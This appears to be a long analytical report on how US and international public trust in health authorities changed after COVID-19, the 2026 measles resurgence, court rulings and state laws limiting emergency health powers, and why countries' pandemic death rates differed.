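The true fall in trust may have been smaller. Participants came from commercial online panels, and the team could only weight their answers to match the population. Until August 2022 the survey asked about trust to handle the coronavirus outbreak, and afterwards about trust "to do what is right". When the team gave both versions to 4,001 people, the answers were strongly correlated, but this does not prove that equal numbers would say "a lot" to each. April 2020 was also an unusual starting point. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who rated doctors' ethics highly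 rose from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020, though by 2023 it was well below the 2019 level. Most of those who stopped saying "a lot" probably moved to "some", since only 11% chose the two lowest answers in 2023.

Trust in the CDC followed a different course. In 2020, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the agency, according to the head of KFF, a health research organisation, quoted in CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*. Republican trust fell heavily during the pandemic. But PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* reports that overall trust in the CDC's recommendations stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025, then dropped to 50% in 2026. The 50% figure comes from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults. The table also shows a January poll by KFF (2026),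 which measured trust in the CDC for vaccine information.

| Share who trust the CDC | Harvard, spring 2025 | Harvard, spring 2026 | KFF, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% | 47% |
| Democrats | 92% | 34% | 55% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% | 46% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% | 43% |

The two 2026 polls found similar overall trust in the CDC but differed on which party trusts it more. The questions differed, and Republicans may trust the CDC under its new leaders on subjects such as diet while remaining wary of vaccines. Both organisations found a steep fall in trust among Democrats, 88% of whom had trusted the CDC in KFF's September 2023 poll. Adkins (2026), in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, reports that only 26% of adults told Gallup in September 2026 that the CDC was doing an excellent or good job, compared with 66% in 2003.

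Americans still trust some sources of medical advice. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health poll, 70% still trusted their local health department, down from 82% a year earlier. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) describes surveys in which people lost confidence in national institutions but kept it in their own doctors and nurses. *Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) finds that most people trust scientists to act in the public's interest, though fewer do than before the pandemic.

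### Advice that officials had to take back

One explanation for the loss of trust is that health authorities hid how uncertain they were and treated reasonable critics as dangerous, as the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). Three reversals support their argument.

In February 2020 the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect ordinary people and that health workers needed them. Five weeks later the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. Officials could have said from the start that masks might help but that hospitals had to come first.

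In March 2020 WHO announced on social media that the virus was not airborne. It took WHO more than a year to tell the public clearly that people could catch the virus by breathing in small particles that linger in a badly ventilated room. Meanwhile, many schools and businesses spent money on disinfecting surfaces when they could have been improving ventilation.

Officials also promised too much from vaccines. The large trials had measured whether vaccinated people fell ill, not whether they passed the virus on. But in March 2021 the CDC's director suggested on television that vaccinated people did not carry the virus, and her agency qualified the remark within days. In May the CDC told vaccinated people they could take off their masks indoors, and in July it asked many of them to put the masks back on. The July advice was a sensible response to the spread of the new Delta variant, but it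 looked like a broken promise because officials had not warned people that the earlier advice might change.

Officials may have feared that admitting doubt would put people off vaccination. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested this in 2021 by showing Danes and Americans different descriptions of a vaccine. When the description was open about drawbacks, fewer people said they would take the vaccine, but trust in the health authorities rose. Vague reassurance did not persuade more people to take it, and it lowered trust. A government in the middle of a wave may still be reluctant to be open about drawbacks, because doing so could reduce vaccination in the short run.

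Officials who broke their own rules also measurably damaged public trust. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had driven his family about 260 miles from London during lockdown, although his wife had been ill. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues at University College London, who were already running a large survey, found that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic dropped in England within days and did not recover in the following weeks. There was no comparable drop in Scotland and Wales, where the survey asked people about their own governments. The virus was much the same in all three places, so this is unusually good evidence that the scandal caused the loss of confidence.

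The evidence on school closures and mandates is less clear. Many American districts were still teaching online in early 2021, long after doctors knew that the virus rarely made children seriously ill. Eighth-graders' scores in a national mathematics test fell by eight points between 2019 and 2022. Parents had good reason to be angry, but few studies show whether this made them less willing to follow health advice. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer compared France, Italy, Israel and Switzerland with similar countries and found that rules requiring proof of vaccination or a negative test got more people vaccinated. But in a German survey by Katrin Schmelz and Samuel Bowles, people were less willing to be vaccinated if it was compulsory, especially if they distrusted public institutions. A mandate may therefore increase vaccination at first but make some people more resistant later.

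### Misinformation and party loyalty

Others mainly blame organised campaigns against vaccines. Peter Hotez, an American vaccine scientist, argues in *The Deadly Rise of Anti-Science* (2023) that politicians, broadcasters and activists persuaded about 200,000 Americans to refuse a vaccine that would have saved them.

False claims about vaccines can make people less willing to get vaccinated. Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed false posts about COVID-19 vaccines to 3,000 people in Britain and 3,000 in the United States, and accurate posts to 1,000 in each country. Among people who had planned to get vaccinated, the false posts lowered the share who still definitely intended to by about six percentage points. The experiment measured intentions right after one viewing, so the lasting effect could be smaller, or larger for people who see such posts every day.

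There is weaker evidence that organised campaigns caused most of the damage. In 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, traced about two-thirds of a sample of anti-vaccine posts to twelve people. Facebook replied that those people accounted for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content on its site. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand later combined experiments with data on what American Facebook users saw in early 2021. They found that posts fact-checkers had marked as false were persuasive, but relatively few people saw them. They estimated that posts that raised doubts but were not marked as false reduced vaccination about 46 times as much. One of the most widely seen was an accurate newspaper report that a doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination, which left readers to guess at the cause.

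Party leaders and broadcasters influenced how people interpreted the pandemic. In February 2020, Tucker Carlson warned his Fox News viewers about the virus, while Sean Hannity, on the same network, played it down. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found more cases and deaths that spring in places where more people watched Hannity, even though the two audiences had similar politics.

Neither official mistakes nor false rumours fully explain the distrust. When Perlis and colleagues asked 200 people with little trust in doctors and hospitals for their reasons, 35% said that money came before patients and 27.5% described poor care. Only 13.5% mentioned outside influences and agendas. These complaints are older than the pandemic, and they may have made people more willing to believe both reports of official mistakes and false rumours.

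The drop in trust since 2025 has a clearer cause, because it followed a change of leadership at the federal health agencies and occurred mainly among Democrats. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Kennedy, the health secretary, predicted that this would rebuild trust. Among people who had heard about the cut, KFF found that 53% trusted the agencies less because of it and 14% trusted them more. Kennedy had been one of the twelve people on the campaign group's list, so it is no longer easy to separate official conduct from the campaign against vaccines.

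### Deaths among people who went unvaccinated

Researchers can estimate how many people died of COVID-19 because they were unvaccinated by comparing death rates. If 10 in every 100,000 unvaccinated people of a given age die in a month, compared with 2 in every 100,000 vaccinated people, vaccination would have prevented about 80% of the deaths among the unvaccinated. Using this method, Katherine Jia and colleagues estimated that vaccination could have prevented at least 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated American adults between the end of May 2021, when any adult could get a vaccine, and early September 2022.

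Using another method, researchers at Brown University estimated that 319,000 deaths between January 2021 and April 2022 could have been prevented if each state had kept vaccinating at its fastest pace until every adult had received a vaccine. The estimate includes people who died early in 2021 while still waiting for a dose.

Comparing death rates makes the vaccine look more effective than it was, because vaccinated people were often more careful or in better health. But it also leaves out anyone who died after catching the virus from an unvaccinated person. Some people went unvaccinated because they could not get time off work or had no regular doctor, but in a country that had more vaccine than it could use, refusal must account for a large part of the total.

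Jacob Wallace and colleagues linked death records in Florida and Ohio to voter registration. Before vaccines were widely available, excess death rates among Republicans and Democrats of the same age were similar. From May to December 2021, the Republican rate was 43% higher. The records did not show who was vaccinated, but vaccine refusal is the most likely reason, because the gap appeared after vaccines became widely available and was wider in counties where fewer people were vaccinated.

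### Measles returns

Measles is a good test of whether distrust has spread to other vaccines, because it spreads quickly among groups of unvaccinated people. CDC's *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026) reports 6,943 confirmed cases in 2026 up to 3 December, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025 and the most in any year since 1991. According to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026), 775 patients went to hospital and 12 died, compared with three deaths in 2025. About 97% of patients were unvaccinated or did not know their vaccination status.

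In November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew measles elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. A country loses this status when one chain of infection lasts for 12 months. The Associated Press's *Measles is no longer considered eliminated in the US and Mexico* (2026) calls the US loss largely symbolic. PAHO (2025) had found a year earlier that continuous spread had resumed in Canada, so American politics cannot be the whole explanation.

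One person with measles would infect roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody were immune. If that number is 12, at least 11 people in 12 have to be immune to keep the reproduction number below 1. Two doses of vaccine protect about 97% of recipients, so about 94.5% of people need vaccinating (0.917/0.97), and more if each case would infect more than 12. This is why health authorities aim for 95%.

American kindergartens used to meet that target. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) reports that coverage fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26. The share of children without the full course therefore rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.6%. Parents' religious or personal objections account for the whole increase in exemptions since 2019–20. In the last year, exemptions rose from 3.6%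 to 4.2% of kindergartners, according to CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*. The CDC emphasised in a 2026 statement that coverage "remained high" and had slipped by only 0.1% in a year, which is accurate but leaves out the decline over the previous five years.

The pandemic is probably only part of the cause. The North American outbreaks began in close-knit Mennonite communities, some of which had low vaccination rates long before 2020. The general public has not turned against childhood vaccines either. The share of adults who call them "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, then fell to 57% in 2026, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. At least eight in ten people in both parties told KFF they were confident that the measles vaccine was safe. But a country needs 95% of children vaccinated to keep measles out, so a minority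 too small to change a national poll can allow it to return, especially if its members live near one another.

### Does a long emergency use up trust?

British officials worried in early 2020 that people would tire of restrictions. Anna Petherick and colleagues looked for such fatigue in surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020. People kept their distance from others somewhat less as the months passed, but they wore masks more. Cooperation became harder to sustain when it demanded more of people, but it did not collapse.

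Trust rose in some places during the emergency. In surveys for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, the share of people worldwide with "a lot" of trust in scientists rose from 34% in 2018 to 43% in 2020. A large Chinese study cited by Perlis and colleagues found that trust in doctors rose markedly during China's response. However, people in China may answer surveys cautiously, and crowds in several cities protested against the lockdowns in late 2022. Denmark stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine in April 2021 because of rare blood clots and openly explained why. By September, more than nine in ten Danes over 50 had still received other vaccines.

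A long emergency does not by itself reduce trust, but the United States would enter another one in a weaker position than in 2020. About half of adults now trust the CDC, and which adults trust it may depend on who is president. Brian Castrucci, whose foundation helped run the Harvard poll, told PBS that Republican support might fall if a Democrat returned to the White House. An agency that can persuade only one party's supporters would struggle to get 90% of people to take precautions, even if its advice was good.

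Trust can recover even during an outbreak. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, many Liberians at first distrusted the government's response. Bollyky and colleagues describe how communities there celebrated survivors, and how youth leaders, pastors and imams trained to check households daily for sick people. In Sierra Leone, local teams working with WHO persuaded more people to accept trials of an Ebola vaccine.

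## Legal limits placed on emergency health powers after 2020

In spring 2020, governments that could not count on voluntary cooperation closed businesses and ordered people to stay at home, mostly under laws written for shorter emergencies. American judges and legislators have since cut back many of these emergency powers. In most states a governor could still act as quickly as in March 2020, but in some the orders would lapse within weeks unless the legislature extended them.

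### Where the powers come from

American states regulate public health under what lawyers call the police power, a state's general power to protect its people. *Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement* traces the breadth of this power to the epidemics that had ravaged the colonies, which led the Constitution's drafters to leave the states wide authority over threats to health.

State legislatures have delegated this authority in two ways. Emergency statutes let a governor declare an emergency and issue orders with the force of law. Separate health statutes let state and local health officers isolate the sick, quarantine people exposed to them and close premises, usually without an emergency declaration. *Following the Science?* reports that 42 governors issued stay-at-home orders. Federal health powers are narrower and derive mainly from Congress's authority over interstate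 and foreign commerce.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) was the leading case on emergency health powers for a century. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson refused and faced a $5 fine, worth about $140 in 2020. The Court upheld the order, reasoning that a community may defend itself against an epidemic and that a legislature may leave the details to a board of health. It asked only whether the measure was reasonable, and many judges took the same approach in spring 2020 when they let governors' orders stand.

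### Who may give the order

Wisconsin's highest court was the first to strike down a statewide stay-at-home order. Andrea Palm, who ran the state's health department, had issued the order on 16 April 2020, with penalties of up to 30 days in jail. The legislature sued, and on 13 May the court ruled 4–3 in its favor in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020). The majority held that an order covering everyone in the state was legally a "rule", so Palm should have used the procedure for emergency rules, which gives legislators a chance to object. It also held that her department had no power to confine everybody to their homes, ban travel and close businesses. The ruling left school closures in place and did not consider the governor's own powers.

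*Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (Henning and Grosz, 2020), a briefing for the state's legislators, estimates that making an emergency rule takes at least two weeks. The legislature had asked the judges to leave the Safer at Home order in force briefly while the health department wrote one, but the decision took effect at once. Dane County, which includes the state capital, soon adopted almost the same order locally, according to *Wisconsin Supreme Court Invalidates Safer at Home Order*, a note by the law firm Axley. The Wisconsin Supreme Court later applied the same reasoning to limits on indoor gatherings that Palm had issued in October 2020.

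Michigan's dispute was about how long a governor could maintain a state of emergency without the legislature's approval. A 1976 statute ended an emergency after 28 days unless the legislature extended it, while a 1945 statute set no limit. Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared an emergency under both on 10 March 2020. She requested a 70-day extension, but the legislature extended the emergency only to 30 April. That day, she ended the emergency under the 1976 law and immediately declared it again.

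In *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020), the Michigan Supreme Court held unanimously that Governor Gretchen Whitmer could not get around the 28-day limit on her emergency powers by declaring a new emergency without the legislature's approval. By four votes to three, it also struck down the Emergency Powers of the Governor Act of 1945, the other law she had relied on. The majority thought the act gave the governor lawmaking power indefinitely, with little guidance except that orders be "reasonable" and "necessary". The dissenters replied that a law about unforeseen emergencies could hardly be more precise.

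Losing one source of power matters much less if officials can use another. Within days of the ruling, Michigan's health department reissued mask rules and limits on gatherings under a separate public health code. Pennsylvania officials had no such alternative. The legislature ended the governor's emergency in June 2021, and the acting health secretary ordered masks in schools that August, but in December the state's highest court held that she had lacked the authority.

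### Limits on religious services

Disputes over limits on worship changed the standard judges apply. In May 2020 the Supreme Court voted five to four against blocking California's cap on attendance at religious services, and in July it left a similar cap in Nevada in place. The Regulatory Review's *Religious Freedom or Pandemic Safety?* (2021) notes that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg provided the fifth vote in both cases. Amy Coney Barrett replaced her that autumn.

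On 25 November 2020, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the US Supreme Court voted five to four to block New York's limits on attendance at religious services. The limits were 10 people in the state's "red" zones and 25 in its "orange" zones, even in churches that seated 1,000. Businesses that the state called essential, including camp sites and acupuncturists, had no limit. Because the rules treated worship worse than these businesses, the majority applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its measure is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The majority accepted that stopping COVID-19 was a compelling interest but found that the limits were not narrowly tailored. The state had not claimed that the services had spread the disease, and it could have tied attendance to the size of the building. In a concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that *Jacobson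 v. Massachusetts* (1905) had never suspended the ordinary rules on constitutional rights.

The Court went further in April 2021 in *Tandon v. Newsom*, a challenge to California's rule that no more than three households could gather in a home for any purpose. A five-justice majority held that strict scrutiny applies whenever a state treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise. It judged whether activities were comparable by their risk of infection, not by people's reasons for gathering. Because California let hair salons and cinemas bring more than three households together, it had to show that prayer meetings at home were more dangerous even with the same precautions. Justice Elena Kagan objected that the obvious comparison was with secular gatherings at home, which California limited in the same way. She cited uncontested expert testimony that people at home talk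 for longer, in smaller and less ventilated rooms, and are less likely to wear masks.

This test makes finely graded restrictions legally risky for a state. A congregation can compare itself with any shop or workplace that is exempt, so a blanket closure may be easier to defend in court than milder rules with many exceptions.

### What federal agencies may do

Congress banned many evictions for 120 days in March 2020. After this ban expired, the CDC imposed a broader one, arguing that evicted tenants would spread the virus as they moved. The agency relied on a 1944 law that authorises measures to stop disease crossing state lines and lists examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court ended the ban on 26 August 2021, by six votes to three, in *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs*. The majority said that Congress must speak clearly when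 it gives an agency powers of vast economic and political significance, and asked whether the CDC's reading of the law would also let it order free grocery deliveries. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, pointed out that the same law permits quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions restricts landlords. He also noted that the country was then recording about 150,000 new cases a day.

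The majority reasoned similarly about vaccination at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had told employers with at least 100 staff to require either vaccination or weekly tests and masks, a rule that covered about 84 million workers. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), six justices blocked it because Congress had given OSHA power over workplace hazards, and people could catch COVID-19 anywhere. The dissenters thought the rule fitted OSHA's task, since workers have little control over whom they share a room with. On the same day, the Court let the federal government require vaccination of health care workers at facilities that take federal health insurance money (Howe, 2022, *Fractured court blocks vaccine-or-test requirement for large workplaces*). The federal government can therefore still attach conditions to its funds.

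### What state legislatures changed

The fullest count of new state laws comes from the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Tracking Public Health Authority Changes* (2023). Between January 2021 and 20 May 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health authority and enacted 191 of them. Of these, 65 in 25 states limited emergency authority and 17 in 12 states strengthened it. Thirty laws in 12 states stopped local governments from taking particular measures. The largest group, 163 laws, regulated specific measures such as masks and vaccination, though some of these laws allowed or expanded a measure rather than restricting it. Many laws fall into more than one group.

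In *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders*, Moran-McCabe and Baumle (2022) used a narrower count, including only laws in effect that limit governors or state health officials, and found them in 21 states. Fourteen of those states limited the governor and both state and local health officials, which leaves fewer fallbacks of the kind Michigan used.

| Type of limit | How it works | Example |
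|---|---|---|
| Time limit | An emergency or order lapses unless the legislature extends it | Pennsylvania, 21 days; Kentucky, 30 days; Ohio, 90 days |
| Legislative veto | Lawmakers can cancel an emergency or an order | Ohio, Utah |
| Transfer of authority | Elected officials must approve a health officer's action, or counties can replace a governor's order | North Dakota, Kansas |
| Ban on a measure | Officials may not require it, however long the emergency lasts | Tennessee, COVID-19 vaccination |
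| Limit on local governments | The state can override local orders | Florida |

Ohio's legislature enacted Senate Bill 22 in March 2021 over the veto of Governor Mike DeWine, who belonged to the majority party. The law lets legislators cancel health orders by a resolution that the governor cannot veto. It also lets local health boards quarantine only people who have been diagnosed with a disease or have had direct contact with someone diagnosed.

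In May 2021, Pennsylvania voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that limited a governor's emergency declaration to 21 days and let a simple majority of legislators end an emergency at any time. Governors could previously renew a 90-day emergency on their own, and the state's highest court had ruled in 2020 that legislators could not end one without the governor's signature or a two-thirds majority. Because the new limits are in the state constitution, a later legislature cannot undo them with an ordinary law.

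The most sweeping recent ban is Idaho's Medical Freedom Act, in force since July 2025. With some exceptions, it bars governments, businesses and schools from requiring a "medical intervention" as a condition of employment, entry or service. The term covers anything done to diagnose or prevent a disease, including tests and vaccines. The Act applies to any disease, while earlier bans in other states mostly concerned COVID-19. Governor Brad Little vetoed the first version, partly because it might have stopped schools from sending sick children home. Idaho also banned mask mandates by public bodies in 2025.

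Courts are still extending the rulings on worship. In December 2025 the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider a case in which Amish families and schools challenged New York's vaccination rules for pupils. Some governors have used emergency powers to widen access to vaccines. New York had limited its governor's powers in 2021, but in September 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul declared an emergency so that pharmacists could give COVID-19 vaccines without a doctor's prescription.

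### March 2020 under the new limits

The table applies Pennsylvania's 21-day limit, Ohio's legislative veto, Wisconsin's rulemaking requirement and Idaho's bans together to the measures Michigan took in 2020. No state has this exact combination.

| Michigan's measure | Could this state do the same? |
|---|---|
| Emergency declaration, 10 March | Yes, until 31 March unless the legislature extends it |
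| School closures, 16 March | Yes, until 31 March |
| Closure of restaurants and bars to diners, 16 March | Yes, until 31 March |
| Halt to non-essential medical procedures, 20 March | Yes, until 31 March |
| Stay-at-home order, 23 March | Yes, for eight days, but with worship treated no worse than comparable activities |
| Isolation of individual patients | Yes, with no need for an emergency |
| Mask requirement in enclosed public places, late April | No |

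The time limit would not have delayed any of the March orders, although the legislature could have cancelled them sooner. The danger would have come at the end of the month if legislators had let the emergency lapse and the health department had only then begun an emergency rule. The state would then have had no general restrictions until about 14 April. In those two weeks, infections would have roughly doubled if they grew as slowly as England's did under voluntary advice, or grown about fifteenfold at England's earlier pace. The lower figure is more realistic, since frightened people would not have gone straight back to normal. A well-advised department would also have started on the rule in mid-March.

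Michigan's experience suggests that a legislature would not let an emergency lapse early in a pandemic. The state already had a 28-day limit on emergencies unless the legislature extended them. Its Republican legislature gave a Democratic governor an extension in early April 2020, when deaths were rising quickly, but refused another at the end of the month. A time limit probably matters most after the first peak, when the public is tired and the benefit of further restrictions is less obvious.

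The bans would have made little difference in March 2020, when there was no vaccine, tests were scarce and officials were still advising against masks. They would have mattered more from the following autumn. They would also apply to a much deadlier disease unless the legislature repealed them in time.

### Evidence from later outbreaks

Moran-McCabe and Baumle found no evaluations of the new laws' effects as of May 2022, and the evidence since then is thin. The best natural experiment is the Wisconsin ruling, which ended a stay-at-home order on a date unrelated to the local course of the epidemic. Dhaval Dave and colleagues compared Wisconsin with a weighted mix of similar states and found no clear effect on people's movements, cases or deaths in the following two weeks. That is a short period for deaths, and several counties had issued their own orders. The study also measured the effect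 of ending a lockdown after seven weeks, which may differ from the effect of preventing officials from imposing one.

In August 2021, as the Delta variant caused one of Kentucky's worst waves, the state's Supreme Court cleared the way for laws that limited the governor's emergency orders to 30 days. Governor Andy Beshear called a special session, and within three days legislators had extended the state of emergency to January and abolished a statewide mask requirement for schools. Most school districts then required masks themselves. The legislature acted quickly, but it chose a weaker policy than the governor wanted.

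Measles outbreaks have tested only the narrower powers, such as keeping pupils out of school. South Carolina is one of the 21 states with new limits, but in October 2025 its officials still excluded more than 150 exposed, unvaccinated pupils from school for 21 days. The outbreak nevertheless grew to more than 900 cases. No state has needed to close businesses over measles, because an effective vaccine already exists. States have therefore not yet had to use the new laws to respond to a disease like COVID-19 in early 2020, when there was no vaccine.

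### Speed and consent

Critics of the limits think they will lead to more deaths. Moran-McCabe and Baumle argue that an effective response needs rapid legal action, that the next emergency may look nothing like COVID-19, and that weaker powers will most harm the communities the pandemic hit hardest. Procedural requirements alone can block a health measure. After the SARS epidemic, *Making State Public Health Laws Work for SARS Outbreaks* warned that some states' requirements for a court hearing before detention would be unworkable in a large outbreak, because officials would have to hold people illegally or let them go. Legislatures can also be hard to assemble. Many suspended their sessions in March 2020, and some normally meet for only a few months a year or only every other year.

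Defenders of these limits reply that an emergency that lasts for months no longer justifies bypassing the legislature. The federal public health emergency lasted more than three years. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2020) notes that the Wisconsin ruling did not rest on an individual right, and argues that legal limits on officials also protect liberty. Restrictions may have more legitimacy, and perhaps win more cooperation, if elected representatives from both parties have voted for them. Emergency rule can also weaken controls on spending. *Emergency powers, anti‐corruption, and policy failures during the COVID‐19 pandemic* describes a bill in Puerto Rico that would have limited the length of emergencies and regulated emergency purchases, partly to prevent corruption. The governor vetoed it in January 2022, saying that existing law was sufficient.

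The defenders' argument is strong for renewable time limits, which let a governor act freely in the first weeks but require an explanation for continuing after that. It is much weaker for permanent bans, because a legislature that forbids a measure before anyone knows what the next disease is like has not really considered whether that disease justifies it. The legal scholar Lindsay Wiley, whose proposals Moran-McCabe and Baumle recommend, would put renewable time limits on health officials' measures, require officials to be open about their reasons, scale the response to the threat, and make states support the people they restrict. She would use criminal penalties only where nothing milder works.

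### Spain and Britain

Spain's government confined people to their homes on 14 March 2020 under a "state of alarm", which the cabinet can declare for 15 days before it needs parliament's approval. In July 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled, by six votes to five, that the confinement had been unlawful. The majority thought it had suspended freedom of movement altogether, which requires a "state of exception" and a parliamentary vote beforehand. Under that ruling, a government would have to wait for the vote before confining people, and could keep a state of exception for at most 60 days. In October the court also ruled against a later six-month extension of a state of alarm. Parliament had approved the extension, but in the judges' view it had given up its duty to keep checking whether the measures were still necessary.

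British ministers had much more freedom. Johnson announced England's lockdown on 23 March 2020, and ministers made it law three days later under a 1984 public health act, using an urgent procedure that let them act first and seek approval afterwards. The House of Commons did not debate the regulations until 4 May, and the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge to them that December. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), Hallett calls for more parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers and for easy-to-understand laws and guidance. Parliament could provide that scrutiny without delaying a lockdown by letting ministers act at once and voting within days. Ministers already had the power to act sooner in March 2020, so a lack of legal power did not cause Britain's delay.

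## What adaptation achieved and why countries fared differently

Many people changed their behaviour in March 2020 before any law required it. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) measured this in the United States with location data from about 45 million mobile phones, which showed how many customers visited 2.25 million businesses. A simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the effect of stay-at-home orders, because the outbreaks that prompted the orders also frightened customers. The study therefore compared businesses in the same local area but on opposite sides of a state or county border. For example, Moline, Illinois, was under an order, while Davenport, just across the river in Iowa, never was.

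Customer visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and mid-April, and legal orders explain only about 7 percentage points of that. People mostly stayed away by choice, apparently because they feared infection. Visits fell more where more people had died nearby, and customers moved from the busiest shops to quieter ones. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%. Goolsbee and Syverson later found similarly small effects when more states lifted orders that summer and when some reimposed them in the winter.

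The method misses some of the orders' effects. If news of the Illinois order also kept people in Iowa at home, the comparison counts their caution as voluntary. The economists also conceded to Chicago Booth, the business school where both taught, that customer visits are a poor guide to what happened in factories. Syverson added that the result does not mean lockdowns are useless. People have more reason to protect themselves than to protect strangers. If caution alone had lowered the reproduction number to 1.05, a further 7% cut in infections would have brought it below 1.

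In March 2020 Imperial College London estimated that about 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody changed their behaviour. By the end of March 2021, when most older Americans had received a vaccine dose, about 550,000 had died. The estimate was deliberately a worst case, but the gap of more than 1.6 million deaths gives a rough idea of what voluntary caution and official restrictions together achieved before vaccines. The blog essay *Always Account for Adaptation* argues that people who saw the pandemic coming commonly made the mistake of assuming society would not adapt to the virus.

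### Work, incomes and hospital care

Many people could stay at home because they could work there, but cleaners, nurses and bus drivers still had to go out. Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimated that Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid workdays in 2019 and about 60% in May 2020. Better-paid workers benefited most. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do only 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that the share was lower in poor countries.

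Governments replaced much of the income that other workers lost. Britain's furlough scheme supported 11.7 million jobs in total, at a cost of about £70 billion, and unemployment peaked at just over 5%. In the United States, the poverty rate after taxes and benefits fell from about 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020, despite a severe recession. Paying people quickly also made fraud easier. Congress's auditor later estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in American unemployment benefits.

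Hospital care improved within months. Leora Horwitz and colleagues found that the death rate among COVID-19 patients in a New York hospital group fell from 25.6% in March 2020 to 7.6% in August. Both rates are adjusted for patients' age and how ill they were on arrival. Doctors had learned to turn patients onto their fronts and to delay putting them on ventilators, but the wards were also much less crowded by summer.

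The best-documented improvement was the steroid dexamethasone. Steroids reduce inflammation but can weaken the body's defences against a virus, and in early 2020 WHO advised against using them routinely for COVID-19. The RECOVERY trial randomly assigned 2,104 patients to the drug and 4,321 to usual care, then counted deaths within 28 days.

| Patient's condition at the start | Died with usual care | Died with dexamethasone |
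|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| Receiving oxygen only | 26.2% | 23.3% |
| Not receiving oxygen | 14.0% | 17.8% |

Dexamethasone saved about one life for every eight ventilated patients treated. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them, so doctors also learned not to give it to them.

### Keeping the virus out until vaccines arrived

Death rates differed greatly between countries. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared age-adjusted excess deaths in 193 places during 2020 and 2021.

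| Group | Excess deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age |
|---|---|
| Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan | −2 |
| Western Europe | 27 |
| United States and Canada | 69 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 171 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 312 |

These are averages in which a small country counts as much as a large one, and the African figure relies heavily on modelling.

The five places in the first row tried to eliminate the virus instead of slowing it down. Baker, who helped to make the case for elimination in New Zealand, and his co-authors stress the contrast with an average of 166.5 deaths per 100,000 in the other 188 places. But many of those are poor countries with weak health systems. Western Europe is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is about 30. Among the richest third of islands, those that closed their borders for longest had about the same excess mortality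 as those with shorter closures. Among a smaller group of islands with corruption data, the apparent benefit of a long closure shrank after adjustment for corruption. Good government may therefore explain part of the success of the places that chose elimination.

Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It quarantined people arriving from abroad, often at home, and tracked their phones to make sure they stayed there. The government rationed masks while domestic factories increased production. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and never ordered a full lockdown, though it closed schools and many venues during an outbreak in May 2021.

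Japan kept deaths low without trying to eliminate the virus. Its government had no legal power to confine people, so it asked them to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. Local health centres traced clusters of cases, and most people wore masks. Japan also kept its border closed to most foreigners for long periods. After adjusting for the age of its population, which is one of the world's oldest, Japan had fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 than expected. South Korea, which tested early, also kept deaths low without an elimination policy.

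New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020 and locked down on 25 March, when it had about 200 cases and no deaths. By early June it had no known cases. Its elimination strategy combined prevention at the border with adaptation inside the country. Arrivals spent 14 days in a guarded facility, and residents lived fairly normally for most of the next 14 months while companies developed vaccines. By January 2024 COVID-19 had caused or contributed to about 5,500 deaths, a rate roughly a third of the American one. Nearly all of these deaths came after most adults had been able to get vaccinated.

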